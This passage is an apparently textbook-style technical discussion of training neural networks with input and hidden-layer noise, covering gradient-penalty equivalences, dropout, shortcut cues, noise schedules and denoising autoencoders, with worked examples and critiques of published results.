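Mathematicians call a penalty of this type, on the size of a function's derivatives, Tikhonov regularization. (Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of one half in the curvature term, which looks like a slip. It reappears in a recent restatement by Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, and it does no harm, because the term drops out.)

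The gradient penalty makes the network smoother, meaning that small changes to the image have less effect on the output. The penalty is largest for functions that oscillate rapidly. The wave $\sin(kx)$ has an average squared slope of $k^2/2$, so doubling the number of oscillations quadruples the penalty. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result for noise added throughout a network.

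Bishop's argument applies near the end of training. Earlier, outputs can be systematically too high or too low, and Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) warn in *Adding noise to the input of a model* that the curvature term may then reward sharp bends. For example, if the output on an image is too high, a narrow peak there lowers the noisy loss, because noise mostly moves the image to places where the output is lower. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) derives a similar penalty for a network that decodes speech from brain recordings and notes that the approximation improves as training converges.

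The equivalence in Bishop's title is only approximate, even after training has converged. The curvature term is tiny at the optimum, but it still affects where the optimum lies. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line, the correct output is $\sin x$, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.1. Minimising the noisy loss then gives a sine wave with an amplitude about 5% smaller than the original, whereas minimising the loss with the gradient penalty gives one about 9% smaller. The penalty therefore smooths the function in the same way as the noise but, in this case, nearly twice as much. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, similarly concluded that input noise produces penalties "related to, but distinct from" those of standard regularization.

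In practice, adding noise and penalising the gradient can give almost identical results. Rifai and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 10,000 test images. The test error was 1.82% with ordinary training, 1.33% with Gaussian noise and 1.31% with an explicit gradient penalty, so the two methods differed by only two images. On USPS, a second collection of digits, both reduced the error from 5.74% to 4.85%. Penalising large weights helped less on both collections. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so these experiments showed a reduction in the sampling gap but did not test the shift gap.

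### Linear models and ridge regression

For a linear model, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, no approximation is necessary. The gradient is the weight vector $w$ itself, all second derivatives are zero, and for noise of any size

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x-y)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

This is the loss for ridge regression, a standard statistical method that penalises the sum of the squared weights. Noise penalises large weights because a weight of 10 multiplies the noise on its pixel by 10 along with the signal. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, note that the match is exact for linear regression but only approximate for most other models.

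### The curvature of the loss, and impulse noise

A recent analysis appears to contradict Bishop. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, which mainly concerns when to switch noise on and off during training, describes Gaussian noise as a penalty on curvature, with no gradient term. But the curvature here belongs to the loss $L$, not to the network's output $f$. For any smooth loss,

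$$\mathbb{E}[L(x+\varepsilon)] \approx L(x) + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla^2 L$$

and for the squared error, differentiating twice gives

$$\nabla^2 L = 2\|\nabla f\|^2 + 2(f-y)\nabla^2 f$$

Substituting this gives exactly the expansion above, as Rifai and colleagues also show. The curvature of the loss therefore includes the squared gradient of the output. For example, a linear model's output has no curvature, but its squared error is a parabola with curvature $2\|w\|^2$.

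Impulse noise has an additional effect because it does not average to zero. A black pixel can stay black or turn white, so on average the noise makes it lighter, and a white pixel on average gets darker. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise replaces a fraction $\nu$ of them with 0 or 1, the average change to pixel $i$ is $\nu(\tfrac12-x_i)$. Wiemann and colleagues obtain

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L + \nu\sum_i\big(\tfrac12-x_i\big)\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\nu}{2}\sum_i\big(\tfrac12-x_i+x_i^2\big)\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

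The sum of first derivatives has no counterpart for Gaussian noise. The sum gives most weight to pure black and pure white pixels and none to mid-grey ones. Since the average corrupted image is the original faded towards grey, the sum is roughly the change in loss when the image loses contrast.

Wiemann and colleagues call this term a regularization of the gradient, which slightly overstates its effect, because it can be negative and, under squared loss, vanishes wherever the network fits the label exactly. At those points, the sum of second derivatives becomes $\nu\sum_i(\tfrac12-x_i+x_i^2)(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$. This is a gradient penalty like the one for Gaussian noise, except that it weights black and white pixels twice as heavily as mid-grey ones.

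The formula may predict the size of the effect poorly. A jump from black to white is a large change in a pixel, and the experiments used values of $\nu$ as high as 0.65. The derivation also drops terms proportional to $\nu^2$, one for every pair of pixel values, or about 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 image.

Impulse noise most strongly penalises reliance on the pixels that make up a white marking on a dark X-ray, but a network can still use the marking as a cue. If the noise corrupts a quarter of the marking's pixels, the other three quarters stay intact, and the network can rely a little on each of the marking's pixels.

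### A faint shortcut and a strong one

The two-weight network from the previous section shows what the penalty does to shortcuts. The label $y$ is again $+1$ or $-1$, but the cues can now have any strength: the lung shadow gives the network $x_1=cy$, and a shortcut gives it $x_2=ay$. With output $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and squared loss, the expected loss under Gaussian noise is the same for every image:

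$$(1-cw_1-aw_2)^2+\sigma^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

If $c=1$ and $a=0.1$, the shortcut is faint, perhaps a slight tint from one scanner. A network that used only the tint would need a weight of 10 to produce the right output, and noise would add $100\sigma^2$ to its loss. A network that used only the shadow would need a weight of 1, and noise would add $\sigma^2$. Without noise, both would have a loss of zero.

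Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best combination:

$$w_1=\frac{c}{a^2+c^2+\sigma^2},\qquad w_2=\frac{a}{a^2+c^2+\sigma^2}$$

The shadow contributes $cw_1$ to the output and the shortcut contributes $aw_2$, so their contributions are in the ratio $c^2$ to $a^2$. With the faint tint, the shadow contributes 100 times as much. If the tint later reverses and points to the wrong label, the network is still right every time.

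If the bright marking, with $a=3$, replaces the tint, it contributes nine times as much as the shadow. This ratio doesn't depend on $\sigma$, so adding noise doesn't change it. More noise shrinks both contributions by the same factor. The marking contributes 0.90 and the shadow 0.10 when $\sigma$ is close to zero, and they contribute 0.47 and 0.05 when $\sigma$ is 3. If the marking reverses at another hospital, every prediction is wrong, whatever the value of $\sigma$.

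In this example both cues are perfectly reliable, and a network that started with zero weights would settle on the same ratios without noise. Noise changes the outcome when one cue is more reliable than the other. The table gives the weights that minimise the expected loss if one cue always matches the label and the other matches it in 90% of images. Accuracy is for images without added noise.

| Shortcut | Shadow | $\sigma$ | Shortcut's contribution | Shadow's contribution | Accuracy at first hospital | Accuracy if shortcut reverses |
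|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tint (0.1), always matches | 90% match | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Tint (0.1), always matches | 90% match | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 90% | 90% |
| Marking (3), always matches | 90% match | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Marking (3), always matches | 90% match | 1 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 100% | 0% |
| Marking (3), 90% match | Always matches | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Marking (3), 90% match | Always matches | 1 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 90% | 10% |

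With the tint, noise makes the network rely on a sturdier cue instead of a fragile one, as its advocates hope, and accuracy after the reversal rises from 0% to 90%. Accuracy at the first hospital falls by 10 points, so a developer who tested only on held-out images from that hospital would reject the noise. With a marking that always matches the label, noise makes almost no difference.

The last two rows show a more worrying case, in which the shadow is the better guide and a network trained without noise does not use the marking at all. Noise makes the shadow harder to read but hardly affects the marking, so the network begins to rely on the marking and does worse at both hospitals. Noise removes faint cues that need large weights and leaves strong ones, regardless of which is the shortcut.

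Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a result of this kind for ridge regression, so it also applies to a linear model trained with noise. In their setting, the label depends only on a core feature, such as a boat, but the picture also contains a correlated spurious feature, such as blue water. They measure reliance on the water by replacing the boat with an unrelated object and checking whether the output still varies with the original label. With enough data and no penalty, this reliance is zero on average, and adding a penalty introduces it. They also proved that the penalty with the lowest error on new images from the same source lies in a range where this reliance grows with the penalty. Tuning $\sigma$ on held-out images could therefore make the model rely somewhat on a shortcut.

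The opposite effect can also occur. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found conditions under which penalising large weights in linear regression raises accuracy and lowers reliance on the spurious feature. The spurious patterns in that work are rare in the training data, which might explain the difference. In the same work, adding noise lowered test accuracy because it blurred the useful feature together with the spurious one.

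### Large noise

The Taylor expansion holds only if the network's output is close to a simple curve over the distance that the noise moves an image. Grandvalet et al. (1997) showed in *Noise Injection* that the approximation's accuracy depends on how smooth the network is overall, so a $\sigma$ that is small enough for one network can be too large for another.

For large noise there is an exact answer, if the network is flexible enough to represent any function. Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, showed that the ideal output is a weighted average of all the training labels:

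$$f(x)=\frac{\sum_i k(x-x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_j k(x-x_j)}$$

Here $k$ is the probability density of the noise, so training images close to $x$ count the most. Take two training images a distance $d$ apart, with labels $-1$ and $+1$. On the positive image, the ideal output is $\tanh(d^2/4\sigma^2)$. If $\sigma$ is a tenth of $d$, the output is 1 to many decimal places. If $\sigma$ is half of $d$, it is 0.76, and if $\sigma$ equals $d$, it is 0.24, because that much noise largely mixes up the two labels.

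Koistinen and Holmstrom tested this on an artificial problem with two classes and four input values, where the best possible error was 11.6%. With 44 training examples, the average error was 28.1% for ordinary training, 18.9% for training with noise and 20.1% for the weighted average itself. They chose the amount of noise by leaving out one training example at a time and checking how well the others predicted where it lay. They warned against choosing the amount blindly.

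The weighted average also shows that the noise adds little more than the assumption that images with similar pixel values should have the same label. Nothing in the formula depends on what pneumonia looks like or on what changes between hospitals.

### Classification losses

Most image classifiers train on the logarithmic loss and not on squared error. The expansion still works, but the penalty changes. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to one of two classes and $f$ is the number it converts into that probability, Bishop's result becomes

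$$\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla f\|^2$$

Camuto and colleagues give the version for many classes. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99% sure. So, as Wager and colleagues observe, a network can reduce the penalty by becoming less sensitive or more confident.

A network can't easily keep using a faint cue this way, because the approximation underestimates the true penalty for very confident predictions, as Wager and colleagues found. Suppose a network relies only on the tint, with $a=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, and has a weight of 46, which makes it 99% sure on clean images. The approximation gives a penalty of 0.10. But noise moves the output by as much as the tint does and reverses the prediction in 16% of cases, so the true increase in the average loss is about 0.46.

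The result for the strong marking is the same with logarithmic loss. For a linear model and Gaussian noise, the expected loss depends only on the clean output for the correct label and the length of the weight vector. The shortest weight vector that produces any given clean output splits the contributions 9 to 1.

### Changes that are not independent from pixel to pixel

The penalty measures sensitivity to small, independent changes in each pixel value, but real changes in conditions usually alter many pixels together. Suppose a new camera makes every value in a CIFAR-10 image brighter by 0.1. As a vector, this change has length $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$, about the same as Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$. If a network depends on average brightness, with the same small weight $g$ on all 3,072 values, the new camera shifts its output by $307g$ because all the changes add up. The noise typically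 moves it by only $5.5g$ because most of the changes cancel. If $g$ were large enough for the new camera to shift the output by 1, training with this noise would add only 0.0003 to the loss, so it would do little to reduce the network's dependence on brightness.

Jacobsen and colleagues describe the same weakness geometrically. Realistic images occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and random noise almost always points away from it. If real images near a given one varied in 30 independent directions, only about 1% of the squared length of the noise would lie along them. Most of the noise therefore makes the images unrealistic. They tried noise that follows the surface and showed that it penalises the network only for sensitivity to changes along the surface. This improved results on strongly curved surfaces, but these were simple three-dimensional shapes,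 such as a rolled-up sheet, for which they had exact formulas. Applying the method to photographs would require first learning the surface from data.

Engineers who know which input changes to expect can match the noise to them. For noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the gradient penalty becomes $\nabla f^\top\Sigma\,\nabla f$, which is large only when the network is sensitive in the directions that the noise covers. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* applies this idea by adding mixtures of physiological artefacts to the training signals to make its speech decoder less sensitive to interference from the body.

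In the two-cue example, adding noise to the marking alone would solve the problem. Any weight on the marking would then raise the loss, while weight on the shadow would not, so the best network would use only the shadow, even if the noise were weak. But the engineers would have to know that the marking was a shortcut, and if they knew that, they could crop it out. If the shortcut were a difference between scanners that nobody had noticed, they could neither target it with noise nor remove it.

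## Noise inside the network, and when to apply it

Adding noise to each pixel separately does a poor job of imitating a new camera that brightens the whole picture, because most of the random changes cancel out. Noise inside the network can imitate this change better. A hidden unit computes a weighted sum of pixel values or of other units' outputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the result, which is called its activation. If a unit computes the average brightness of the image, noise on its activation affects the later layers just as a random change in brightness would, so training pushes those layers to rely less on brightness.

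However, engineers don't choose what the hidden units respond to. The noise can only imitate changes the network already represents, and it affects the unit that detects a lung shadow as much as the one that detects a hospital's marking.

### Hidden units and weights

Training can also reduce the effect of hidden noise by making the activations larger, which does not work for pixel noise. In a network with one hidden unit, whose activation is $h=ux$ and whose output is $f=vh$, Gaussian noise on $h$ adds $\sigma^2v^2$ to the average squared error. If training doubles $u$ and halves $v$, this penalty falls to a quarter, but the output on clean images stays the same and the network remains just as sensitive to changes in the image. A penalty on large weights limits this effect, and so does noise that grows in proportion to the activation.

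Adding noise to the weights of a linear model adds $\sigma^2\|x\|^2$ to the average squared error. This term doesn't depend on the weights, so the best weights are the same as without noise. With more layers, small weight noise adds roughly $\sigma^2\|\partial f/\partial w\|^2$ once the network fits its labels. This favours networks whose output hardly changes when their weights change slightly, which is different from tolerating a change in the image.

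### Dropout

The best-known form of hidden noise is dropout, which silences units at random. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe the procedure:

1. For each training image, keep each unit with probability $p$ and set the activations of the others to zero. Typical values of $p$ are 0.5 for hidden units and 0.8 for input pixels.
2. Calculate the output and the loss with the units that remain.
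3. Change only the weights of this thinned network.
4. Draw a new random set of units for the next image.
5. After training, use all the units, but multiply their outgoing weights by $p$, so that each passes on the same amount as it did on average in training.

A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ thinned versions, and the last step approximates the average of their predictions. On MNIST digits, explicitly averaging the predictions required about 50 thinned networks per image to match this approximation.

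Dropout is meant to stop units from depending on particular other units to correct their errors, because such combinations may work only on the training images. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, dropout in every layer cut the test error from 43.48% to 37.20%. On photographs of house numbers, it cut the error from 3.95% to 2.55%. Training took two to three times as long. With only 100 or 500 MNIST images, dropout gave no improvement because the network could memorise them despite the noise. With very large training sets, the benefit shrank because there was less overfitting to prevent. All the test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the gains concern the sampling gap.

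For a linear model, the average effect of dropout has an exact form. If $\hat w_i=pw_i$ are the scaled weights in use after training and $r_i$ is 1 for a kept input and 0 for a silenced one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-\textstyle\sum_i r_iw_ix_i\big)^2\Big]=\big(y-\textstyle\sum_i\hat w_ix_i\big)^2+\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_i(\hat w_ix_i)^2$$

Gaussian noise penalises the weight on each cue, whereas dropout penalises the cue's contribution to the output. In the hospital example, the bright marking contributed nine times as much as the lung shadow under Gaussian noise. With dropout on the two cues and $p=0.5$, the best network gives each a contribution of one third, however bright the marking is. If the marking reverses at a second hospital, the two contributions cancel and the output favours neither class, rather than being confidently wrong as it would be with Gaussian noise. If the lungs supply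 two separate cues, their combined contribution exceeds the marking's, and the output is correct even then.

But dropout in effect weights a feature by the number of hidden units it excites, so a marking that excites five still outweighs a shadow that excites two. A faint scanner tint also gets as large a share as the shadow, whereas Gaussian noise reduced it to a hundredth of the shadow's. Neither kind of noise identifies the shortcut, and each can favour it where the other would not.

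### One scheme for several methods

By 2014, researchers had several methods for training autoencoders, networks that encode an input and reconstruct it from the code. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, showed that many of them amount to adding noise at different points. Noise on the input alone, with the clean image as the target, gives the denoising autoencoder. For independent noise on the hidden activations, a linear decoder and squared error, the average loss rises by exactly

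$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(\tilde h_i)\,\|w_i\|^2$$

where $\tilde h_i$ is the noisy activation of unit $i$ and $w_i$ lists the weights that carry it to the reconstruction. Different choices of variance then give different methods:

| Noise | Variance of the activation | Related method |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, before the unit's non-linear function | about $\sigma^2s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the function's slope | Contractive autoencoder, which penalises a code that is sensitive to the input |
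| Gaussian, scaled to the activation | $h_i$ | Sparse autoencoder, which keeps most units near zero |
| Dropout | $p(1-p)h_i^2$ | Dropout |

The match with contractive autoencoders holds only if the encoder and decoder share weights. The match with sparse autoencoders is looser, because Poole and colleagues could reproduce a pressure towards zero but not the usual rule that all units should have similar average activations.

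Their experiments suggested that adding noise in two places can work better than adding it in one. On small patches of natural photographs, adding dropout to the hidden units of a denoising autoencoder lowered its reconstruction error from 3.2 to 2.5. A deeper classifier trained directly on MNIST made 154 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits when trained without noise, 110 with dropout, and 85 with Gaussian noise on the inputs and hidden units. But Gaussian noise on the hidden units was little use for pretraining an autoencoder, because its variance is constant and so it only penalises large weights.

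Camuto and colleagues extended the analysis to networks with noise in every layer but the last. For squared error, the main penalty is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\sigma_k^2\,\|J_k\|^2$$

where $J_k$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the activations of layer $k$, and layer 0 is the image. The first term is therefore the gradient penalty for pixel noise. The slopes multiply from layer to layer, so the slope of the last layer enters every term and the slope of the first enters only one. In a six-layer network that is six terms against one, which explains why the layers near the output become the smoothest. Networks trained with this penalty instead of noise had almost the same test loss throughout training.

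Real noise also makes each training step more erratic, an effect that the averaged penalty leaves out. Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021) isolated this effect in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*. They found that Gaussian noise on the activations occasionally produces very large, lopsided changes to the weights, which pull training away from the minima of the loss. In their experiments, networks trained with the averaged penalty alone did better than those trained with the noise itself.

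### What later work kept

The explanation of noise as a penalty has held up better than the standard recipe for dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models that saw each text only once and found that they did better without dropout. This fits dropout's role as a remedy for overfitting to the sample, since a model that never sees an example twice has little opportunity to memorise it. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) reports that dropout of single activations has largely disappeared from the training of the largest language models, while a version that skips whole layers became standard in large vision models.

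Where dropout is still used, its placement matters. *Dropout Universality* (2026) compares uniform dropout with an uneven arrangement on CIFAR-10. Between its lowest point and the end of training, the test loss rose 32% with uniform dropout and 4% with the uneven arrangement. Accuracy was only about 43%, so this is weak evidence about networks that people would use.

For image classifiers, noise inside the network now looks like a modest addition to good image edits. In *Navigating Noise*, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) compared noise on inputs, labels, activations, weights and gradients, giving each method 50 tuning trials. On CIFAR-10, random cropping and flipping roughly halved the error, as did AugMix, which blends several randomly edited copies of an image. Dropout reduced it by a few percentage points. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout and Gaussian noise on activations or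 weights made the network's confidence a slightly worse guide to its accuracy.

### Switching noise on and off

Most of this work keeps the noise on throughout training. Wiemann and colleagues, whose analysis of impulse noise appeared in the previous section, instead switch it on and off. Their main schedule has one noisy epoch, or full pass through the training images, for every five clean ones. (Their table of schedules lists 20 noisy epochs in a run of 100 at this setting, which would mean four clean ones for each noisy one.)

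Moving to noisy images suddenly raises the loss and produces steep gradients, which could undo earlier learning. Wiemann and colleagues therefore measure the size of the last clean gradient and shrink the noisy steps to match:

$$\eta_{\text{noisy}}=f\,\eta\,\frac{\|g_{\text{clean}}\|}{\|g_{\text{noisy}}\|}$$

Here $\eta$ is the usual step size, $g$ is the gradient, and $f$ is set to 0.4, so a noisy step is less than half as long as a clean one. On CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise, removing the rescaling lowered the error on corrupted images from 47.5% to 43.1%, but raised the error on clean images from 24.9% to 27.6%, which is higher than the clean-image error after training without noise.

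In a separate comparison of seven schedules, with impulse noise on 65% of the pixels and noisy epochs in blocks of five, the on-off schedule had the highest final accuracy on both clean and noisy test images. Gradually reducing the noise lost its benefit late in training. A curriculum that moved from clean to noisy images did not reach good accuracy on clean images in the time available. Constant noise was far worse. In the test of different intervals, impulse noise in every epoch gave an error of 42.0% on clean images, compared with 25.7% without noise.

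This comparison is unfair to constant noise, which people would normally use at a lower strength. A stronger baseline would mix clean and noisy images within each epoch, as Ferianc and colleagues do by deciding at random for each batch whether to add noise. None of the seven schedules does this, so the comparison does not show that separate noisy epochs are necessary.

Wiemann and colleagues think the noise helps by knocking the network out of narrow minima of the loss, and that the clean epochs then let it settle in a wider one. If so, the randomness of the noise is useful here, whereas Camuto and colleagues found it harmful in hidden layers. Training with the averaged penalty on the same on-off schedule would help separate the two effects.

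### How large the gains were

The main experiments used a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, and a ResNet50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. The table gives error rates in percent. CIFAR-100-C applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-100. The last column uses whichever noise gave the lower error.

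| Network and test | No noise | Gaussian | Impulse | AugMix | AugMix and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 25.7 | 24.9 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 24.3 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100-C | 52.6 | 47.5 | 49.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 25.8 | 25.5 | 25.1 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet-R | 63.2 | 62.4 | 61.8 | 55.3 | 54.6 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 20.1 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 17.5 |
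| Transformer, ImageNet-R | 55.9 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 48.6 | 48.3 |

The improvement on clean CIFAR-100 images is 0.9 points, less than twice its standard error, so it could be partly luck. The 5.1-point improvement on corrupted images is much too large to be luck. Some of it comes from the three noise corruptions in the test, but the error on the other twelve also fell, from 47.1% to 43.2%.

ImageNet-R matters more for real use because its shift is natural rather than synthetic. On ImageNet-R, the better kind of noise gained 1.4 points for the ResNet50 and 2.1 for the transformer, while AugMix gained 7.9 and 7.3. Noise needs almost no extra computation, which is a fair reason to include it, but anyone with enough compute for AugMix gets most of the benefit from AugMix alone.

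The ImageNet-C results need more caution. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined the mean corruption error by dividing a network's error on each corruption by AlexNet's and averaging the ratios. Wiemann and colleagues use the same name but label their scores as error percentages, and their ImageNet-C scores are generally plain averages of the 15 error rates in their appendix. These scores therefore can't be compared with scores calculated relative to AlexNet.

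On either scale, their ResNet50 does surprisingly badly. Its error without noise was 89.1%. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported 76.7% for a standard ResNet-50 after dividing by AlexNet's errors, and that network's plain error rate would be lower still. In the appendix, a network that misclassifies only 25.8% of unaltered images has an error of 79.1% on images with altered brightness. Something in the preparation of the corrupted images may have raised the error of all the ResNet50s, so the 1.8-point gain from impulse noise is hard to interpret. The ImageNet-R results don't have this problem, since the baseline of 63.2% is close to the 63.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured.

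The largest ResNet50 gain on ImageNet-C also looks overstated. It came from adding impulse noise to SAM, a training method for finding weights whose loss stays low under small changes to them. The main table lists a gain of 3.5 points, but averaging the appendix's error rates for each corruption gives a gain of about 2.3.

For ImageNet, Wiemann and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, meaning that they trained them further. They seem to have fine-tuned the baseline networks too, which makes the comparison fairer than one against networks used as downloaded. The baseline scores are also averages over five random seeds, which would make no sense for a single downloaded network, and the noisy runs needed no additional epochs.

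### Where noise did not help

Combining noise with other methods sometimes increased the error. For example, adding Gaussian noise to Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, raised the ResNet50's error on ImageNet-R from 61.6% to 62.5%. For the transformer, adding impulse noise to Cutout raised the clean error from 19.9% to 20.3% and left the ImageNet-R error unchanged.

Gaussian noise barely improved the SAM-trained transformer's performance on ImageNet-R. Impulse noise raised its error there from 50.5% to 50.6%, and on simulated fog from 64.8% to 66.0%. With AugMix, Gaussian noise left the transformer's ImageNet-R error at 48.6%.

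### Why the two kinds of network might differ

On ImageNet, impulse noise usually helped the ResNet50 more and Gaussian noise usually helped the transformer more. Wiemann and colleagues attribute this to how the networks process images. The early layers of a convolutional network such as ResNet50 process small neighbourhoods of pixels, so the network may rely too heavily on a few pixels, which impulse noise destroys. A transformer can combine information from the whole image. They argue that Gaussian noise hides faint features that extend across the image and forces the transformer to use local detail.

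The argument about transformers conflicts with the arithmetic of independent noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a tint that adds 0.01 to all 3,072 values of a small image is about 5.5 times as large as the noise left after averaging over those values. A feature that adds 0.01 to only nine values is 0.3 times as large as the noise left after averaging over those nine. Gaussian noise therefore hides faint local features much better than faint global ones.

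The CIFAR-100 results don't fit the pattern neatly either. The WideResNet is convolutional, yet Gaussian noise gave it a lower corruption error than impulse noise in all five comparisons, one with noise alone and four with noise added to another method. Impulse noise was better on clean images, often by a very small margin, and also on corrupted images when it was combined with Cutout or SAM and the test left out the noise corruptions. The models also differed in their optimizer, the rule for turning gradients into weight changes. The basic ResNet50 runs used plain stochastic gradient descent, while the transformer and the WideResNet used a variant called AdamW, so the difference on ImageNet could come from the optimizer as well as the architecture.

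Wiemann and colleagues also present, as evidence, maps of the image regions each network focuses on in a few examples. After fine-tuning with impulse noise, the ResNet50's saliency map spreads over more of the object. After fine-tuning with Gaussian noise, the transformer's attention concentrates on a telephone pole in one picture and on the correct dog in another. But the maps are from the pretrained network and the network fine-tuned with noise, and fine-tuning without noise might have changed them in the same way. The ResNet50's map is also based on gradients and the transformer's on attention, so a broader pattern in one and a sharper pattern in the other need not mean that the noise had opposite effects.

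## How a denoising autoencoder learns features

The methods described so far add noise while a network learns to label images. A denoising autoencoder needs no labels, because it learns to reconstruct a clean image from a corrupted copy. Engineers can then reuse its learned features for object recognition. Around 2010, this was one of the few dependable ways to train a network with several hidden layers. It has since fallen out of use for that purpose, but the mathematics of removing noise still shows quite precisely what this kind of training makes a network learn.

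### The copying problem

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder turns the code into an output image $z$. Training adjusts the weights to bring $z$ as close to $x$ as possible. If the code has at least as many numbers as the image has pixels, the network can do this perfectly by passing every pixel through unchanged. The loss is then zero, but the code is no more useful to a classifier than the pixels.

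The traditional way to stop an autoencoder from copying its input was a bottleneck. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, so a code of 50 numbers cannot hold them all and the network has to discard some information. If the network is linear and the loss is squared error, the best it can do is principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that keeps the directions in which the images vary most.

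In 2008, Vincent and colleagues instead allowed the code to be large and changed the task so that copying no longer worked. Suppose each of the 784 pixels receives Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$. A network that copies its input also copies the noise, so its squared error averages $784\times0.25=196$ per image. To do better, it has to learn some regularities in how digits look.

### The algorithm

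The 2008 version used masking and went as follows:

1. Take a clean training image $x$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and ignore its label.
2. Choose a fraction $\nu$ of the pixels at random and set them to 0. Call the result $\tilde x$.
3. Calculate the code $y=s(W\tilde x+b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are adjustable weights and $s(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Calculate the output $z=s(W'y+b')$ with a second set of weights.
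5. Compare $z$ with the clean image $x$, using the loss

$$L(x,z)=-\sum_k\big[x_k\ln z_k+(1-x_k)\ln(1-z_k)\big]$$

6. Change all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeat with another image and a new random choice of pixels.

For a white pixel, $x_k=1$ and the loss is $-\ln z_k$. The loss is 0.11 for an output of 0.9 and 2.3 for an output of 0.1. A network that copied its input would output 0 wherever a white pixel was missing, and its loss there would be enormous. The input doesn't mark which pixels are missing, and a deleted pixel looks just like a black one, so the network has to use the rest of the image to predict whether a pen stroke passes through that pixel.

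The 2010 version added Gaussian noise and impulse noise as alternatives, and used squared error as the loss where pixel values were not close to black or white. It also had an option called emphasis, which weights errors on corrupted pixels more than errors on intact ones, or counts only the errors on corrupted pixels.

One such autoencoder has a single hidden layer, so Vincent and colleagues stacked several to build a deeper network. After training the first, they put clean images through its encoder and used the resulting codes to train a second denoising autoencoder, which learned to restore corrupted codes. A third did the same with the codes of the second. This layer-by-layer training is called pretraining. They then added an output layer for the labels and trained the whole network on clean, labelled images, a stage called fine-tuning. The methods of the previous two sections add noise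 while the network learns the labels, but here noise was used only in pretraining, to shape the features.

As Vincent and colleagues point out, Yann LeCun had already trained networks to undo corruption in 1987, in his doctoral dissertation and in a paper with Patrick Gallinari and others. That work used binary patterns and aimed to build a memory that could recall a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Using the task to find features for a classifier was new in 2008.

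### The digit experiments

Vincent and colleagues tested the method on small, deliberately difficult problems. Most were variations on MNIST, with digits rotated or placed over random pixels or pieces of photographs. Nearly all had 10,000 training images, and all had 2,000 for choosing settings and 50,000 for testing.

They compared three ways of pretraining a network with three hidden layers: a stack of denoising autoencoders, a stack of ordinary autoencoders, and a deep belief network. The deep belief network was the leading method of the time, and each of its layers learns a probability distribution over its inputs. The table gives the test errors from 2010 in percent, with masking as the noise. The 95% confidence margins range from about 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

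| Task | Ordinary autoencoders | Deep belief network | Denoising autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 3.46 | 3.11 | 2.84 |
| Rotated digits | 10.30 | 10.30 | 9.53 |
| Digits on random pixels | 11.28 | 6.73 | 10.30 |
| Digits on photographs | 23.00 | 16.31 | 16.68 |
| Rotated digits on photographs | 51.93 | 47.39 | 43.76 |
| Tall or wide rectangle | 2.41 | 2.60 | 1.99 |
| Tall or wide rectangle, with photographs | 24.05 | 22.50 | 21.59 |
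| Convex or concave shape | 18.41 | 18.63 | 19.06 |

Denoising autoencoders beat ordinary ones on every task except the last, where the difference was within the margin of error. The 2008 results were similar, except that the error on rotated digits was 10.29%, no better than without noise. For that task, the 2010 network masked 25% of the pixels instead of 10%.

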